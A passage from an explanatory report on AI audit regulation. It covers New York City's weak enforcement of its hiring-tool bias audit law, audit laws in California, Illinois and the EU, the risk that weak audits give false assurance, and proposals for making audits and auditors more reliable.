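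Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and they are often unaware of AI screening when employers don't disclose it, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

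The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The number of companies that broke the law may be lower, because the violations are only potential and one company could account for several. Neither review covered employers who should have published an audit and didn't.

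The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had identified. The last two refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, since a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

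The city has since put more effort into enforcement generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions. In October 2026, Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department now has more capacity to enforce the hiring law. Penalties, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and the number of employers that publish audits will show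 whether it does so.

### What other laws require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an audit. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop rules by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor at market rates, but neither whether they pay nor how much may depend on the result.

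The law covers audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits are closer to an accountant's than to a researcher's. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the recognised standards, which gives companies some reason to commission one voluntarily. The audit doesn't decide the case, though. The designated auditors must report each year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish the results of individual audits.

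AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct through the register, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The ban described in the legislature's summary of the final version covers only the period of the audit, which would let auditors negotiate for a job as soon as it ends.

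Bogen told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. That order makes sense, because a state that requires audits before it has competent auditors will get poor audits. It also means California companies could go for years without any audit.

Illinois will require audits sooner, but only of companies that develop the most capable models. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement doesn't apply to a lender that buys a loan tool. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bans the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike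 New York's law, it prohibits the discrimination itself but doesn't require an audit.

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses. It classes tools for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their providers must achieve appropriate accuracy and examine their data for bias. Before selling a high-risk system, providers must also have it assessed against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, including these two, they can do the assessment themselves, so it ranks low on Bogen's independence scale. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

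| Law | Who must have an audit | Who does it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools covered by the law | An independent auditor the employer hires | Every year; enforced since July 2023 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors can apply for state designation | State rules due by January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors may do covered audits | From January 2029 |
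| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems (an assessment before sale) | Usually the provider itself | Originally August 2026; delay proposed |

The US federal government, by contrast, has reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement a low priority, and in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and rejected the EEOC's guidelines. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 now has much less reason to fear a federal investigation. Private lawsuits continue, however. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a case against the software company Workday that tests whether an AI vendor can face discrimination claims under state law. Weaker federal enforcement may also discourage voluntary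 bias audits, because finding a disparity early now gives an employer less protection, while a written record of it could still help someone who sues.

None of these laws requires an audit of business results, probably in part because a company's owners bear most of the loss when a tool wastes money and can demand an explanation without the law's help, which rejected applicants cannot do. Companies that must have their accounts audited get an outside check on their overall profit, but the support assistant's loss of $500 a month would be too small to notice in the total. The closest thing to a legal requirement is in the public sector, where national audit offices can demand records for performance audits. These offices choose which programmes to examine, so most government AI systems may never get such an audit.

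### The charge of false assurance

Critics of AI auditing argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people who see a pass stop looking for problems. Some call this "audit-washing". Bogen warns that a company free to design its own tests may choose those it expects to pass, and argues that doing an assessment shouldn't be enough if the company doesn't fix the problems it finds.

Passing a weak audit can be poor evidence that a hiring tool is unbiased. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 100 tools are seriously biased. A careful audit fails 90% of the biased tools and mistakenly fails 10% of the sound ones. Three biased tools and 63 sound ones pass, so about 5% of the tools that pass are biased. A careless audit also fails 10% of the sound tools, but it fails only 20% of the biased ones. It passes 24 biased tools and 63 sound ones, so about 28% of the tools that pass are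 biased, compared with 30% before the audit. An employer that trusts the careless audit as much as the careful one, and drops its own checks as a result, is worse off than if nobody had audited the tool.

Selective publication can weaken even a careful audit. If every vendor hires up to three careful auditors in turn and publishes only a pass, about 27% of the biased tools will get a published pass, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. Biased tools then make up about 10% of the tools with a published pass, up from about 5%.

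One argument for modest audits is that they leave a record for others to build on. Bogen makes this point about internal assessments, which produce documents that more independent people can check later. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems only because the companies had published their audits. This is a good reason to keep weak audits public, but it doesn't justify treating them as proof that a system is fair.

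### Making audits more reliable

Common standards would stop auditors from choosing whichever measure gives the best result. Bogen suggests professional codes and accreditation, but says these will help only if they are substantive and enforced. Although Local Law 144 has precise formulas, the Comptroller's staff found potential problems with the methods. A precise standard can also encourage companies to do only what it measures.

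Disclosure helps readers judge an audit for themselves. Bogen asks auditors to publish their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they tested. To prevent selective publication, companies would also have to register each audit before it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that readers could see which results companies never published. New York could similarly deal with null compliance by requiring every large employer to state either that it uses a covered tool or why its tools are exempt. Some employers would give false answers, but the city could penalise a false statement more easily than silence.

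Auditors also need oversight. This became clear in American accounting when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from selling it other services than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect audit firms and by restricting the other services they can sell to audit clients. Bogen lists similar restrictions as a way to make AI auditors more independent, along with whistleblower protection and pay that doesn't depend on the findings.

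Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat every audit. If a firm does 200 a year and 20 are faulty, an inspector who rechecks 20 at random has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty audit. California's register will let the public report misconduct and let the state investigate it, but a system that relies on complaints could fail as New York's did, because the people affected by a bad audit rarely know about it.

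Outside researchers can audit companies' systems without being paid by those companies, but they need legal protection. In the United States, researchers who wanted to test job websites with fake profiles feared prosecution under the main computer-hacking law, because the sites' terms of service banned such profiles. They sued, and in 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. A website can still close a researcher's account or bring a civil lawsuit. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but not data about a lender's loan tool or an employer's screening software.

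Researchers who refuse money from the companies they examine need another source of funding, which legal protection wouldn't provide. Experts whom Bogen cites suggest public funding.
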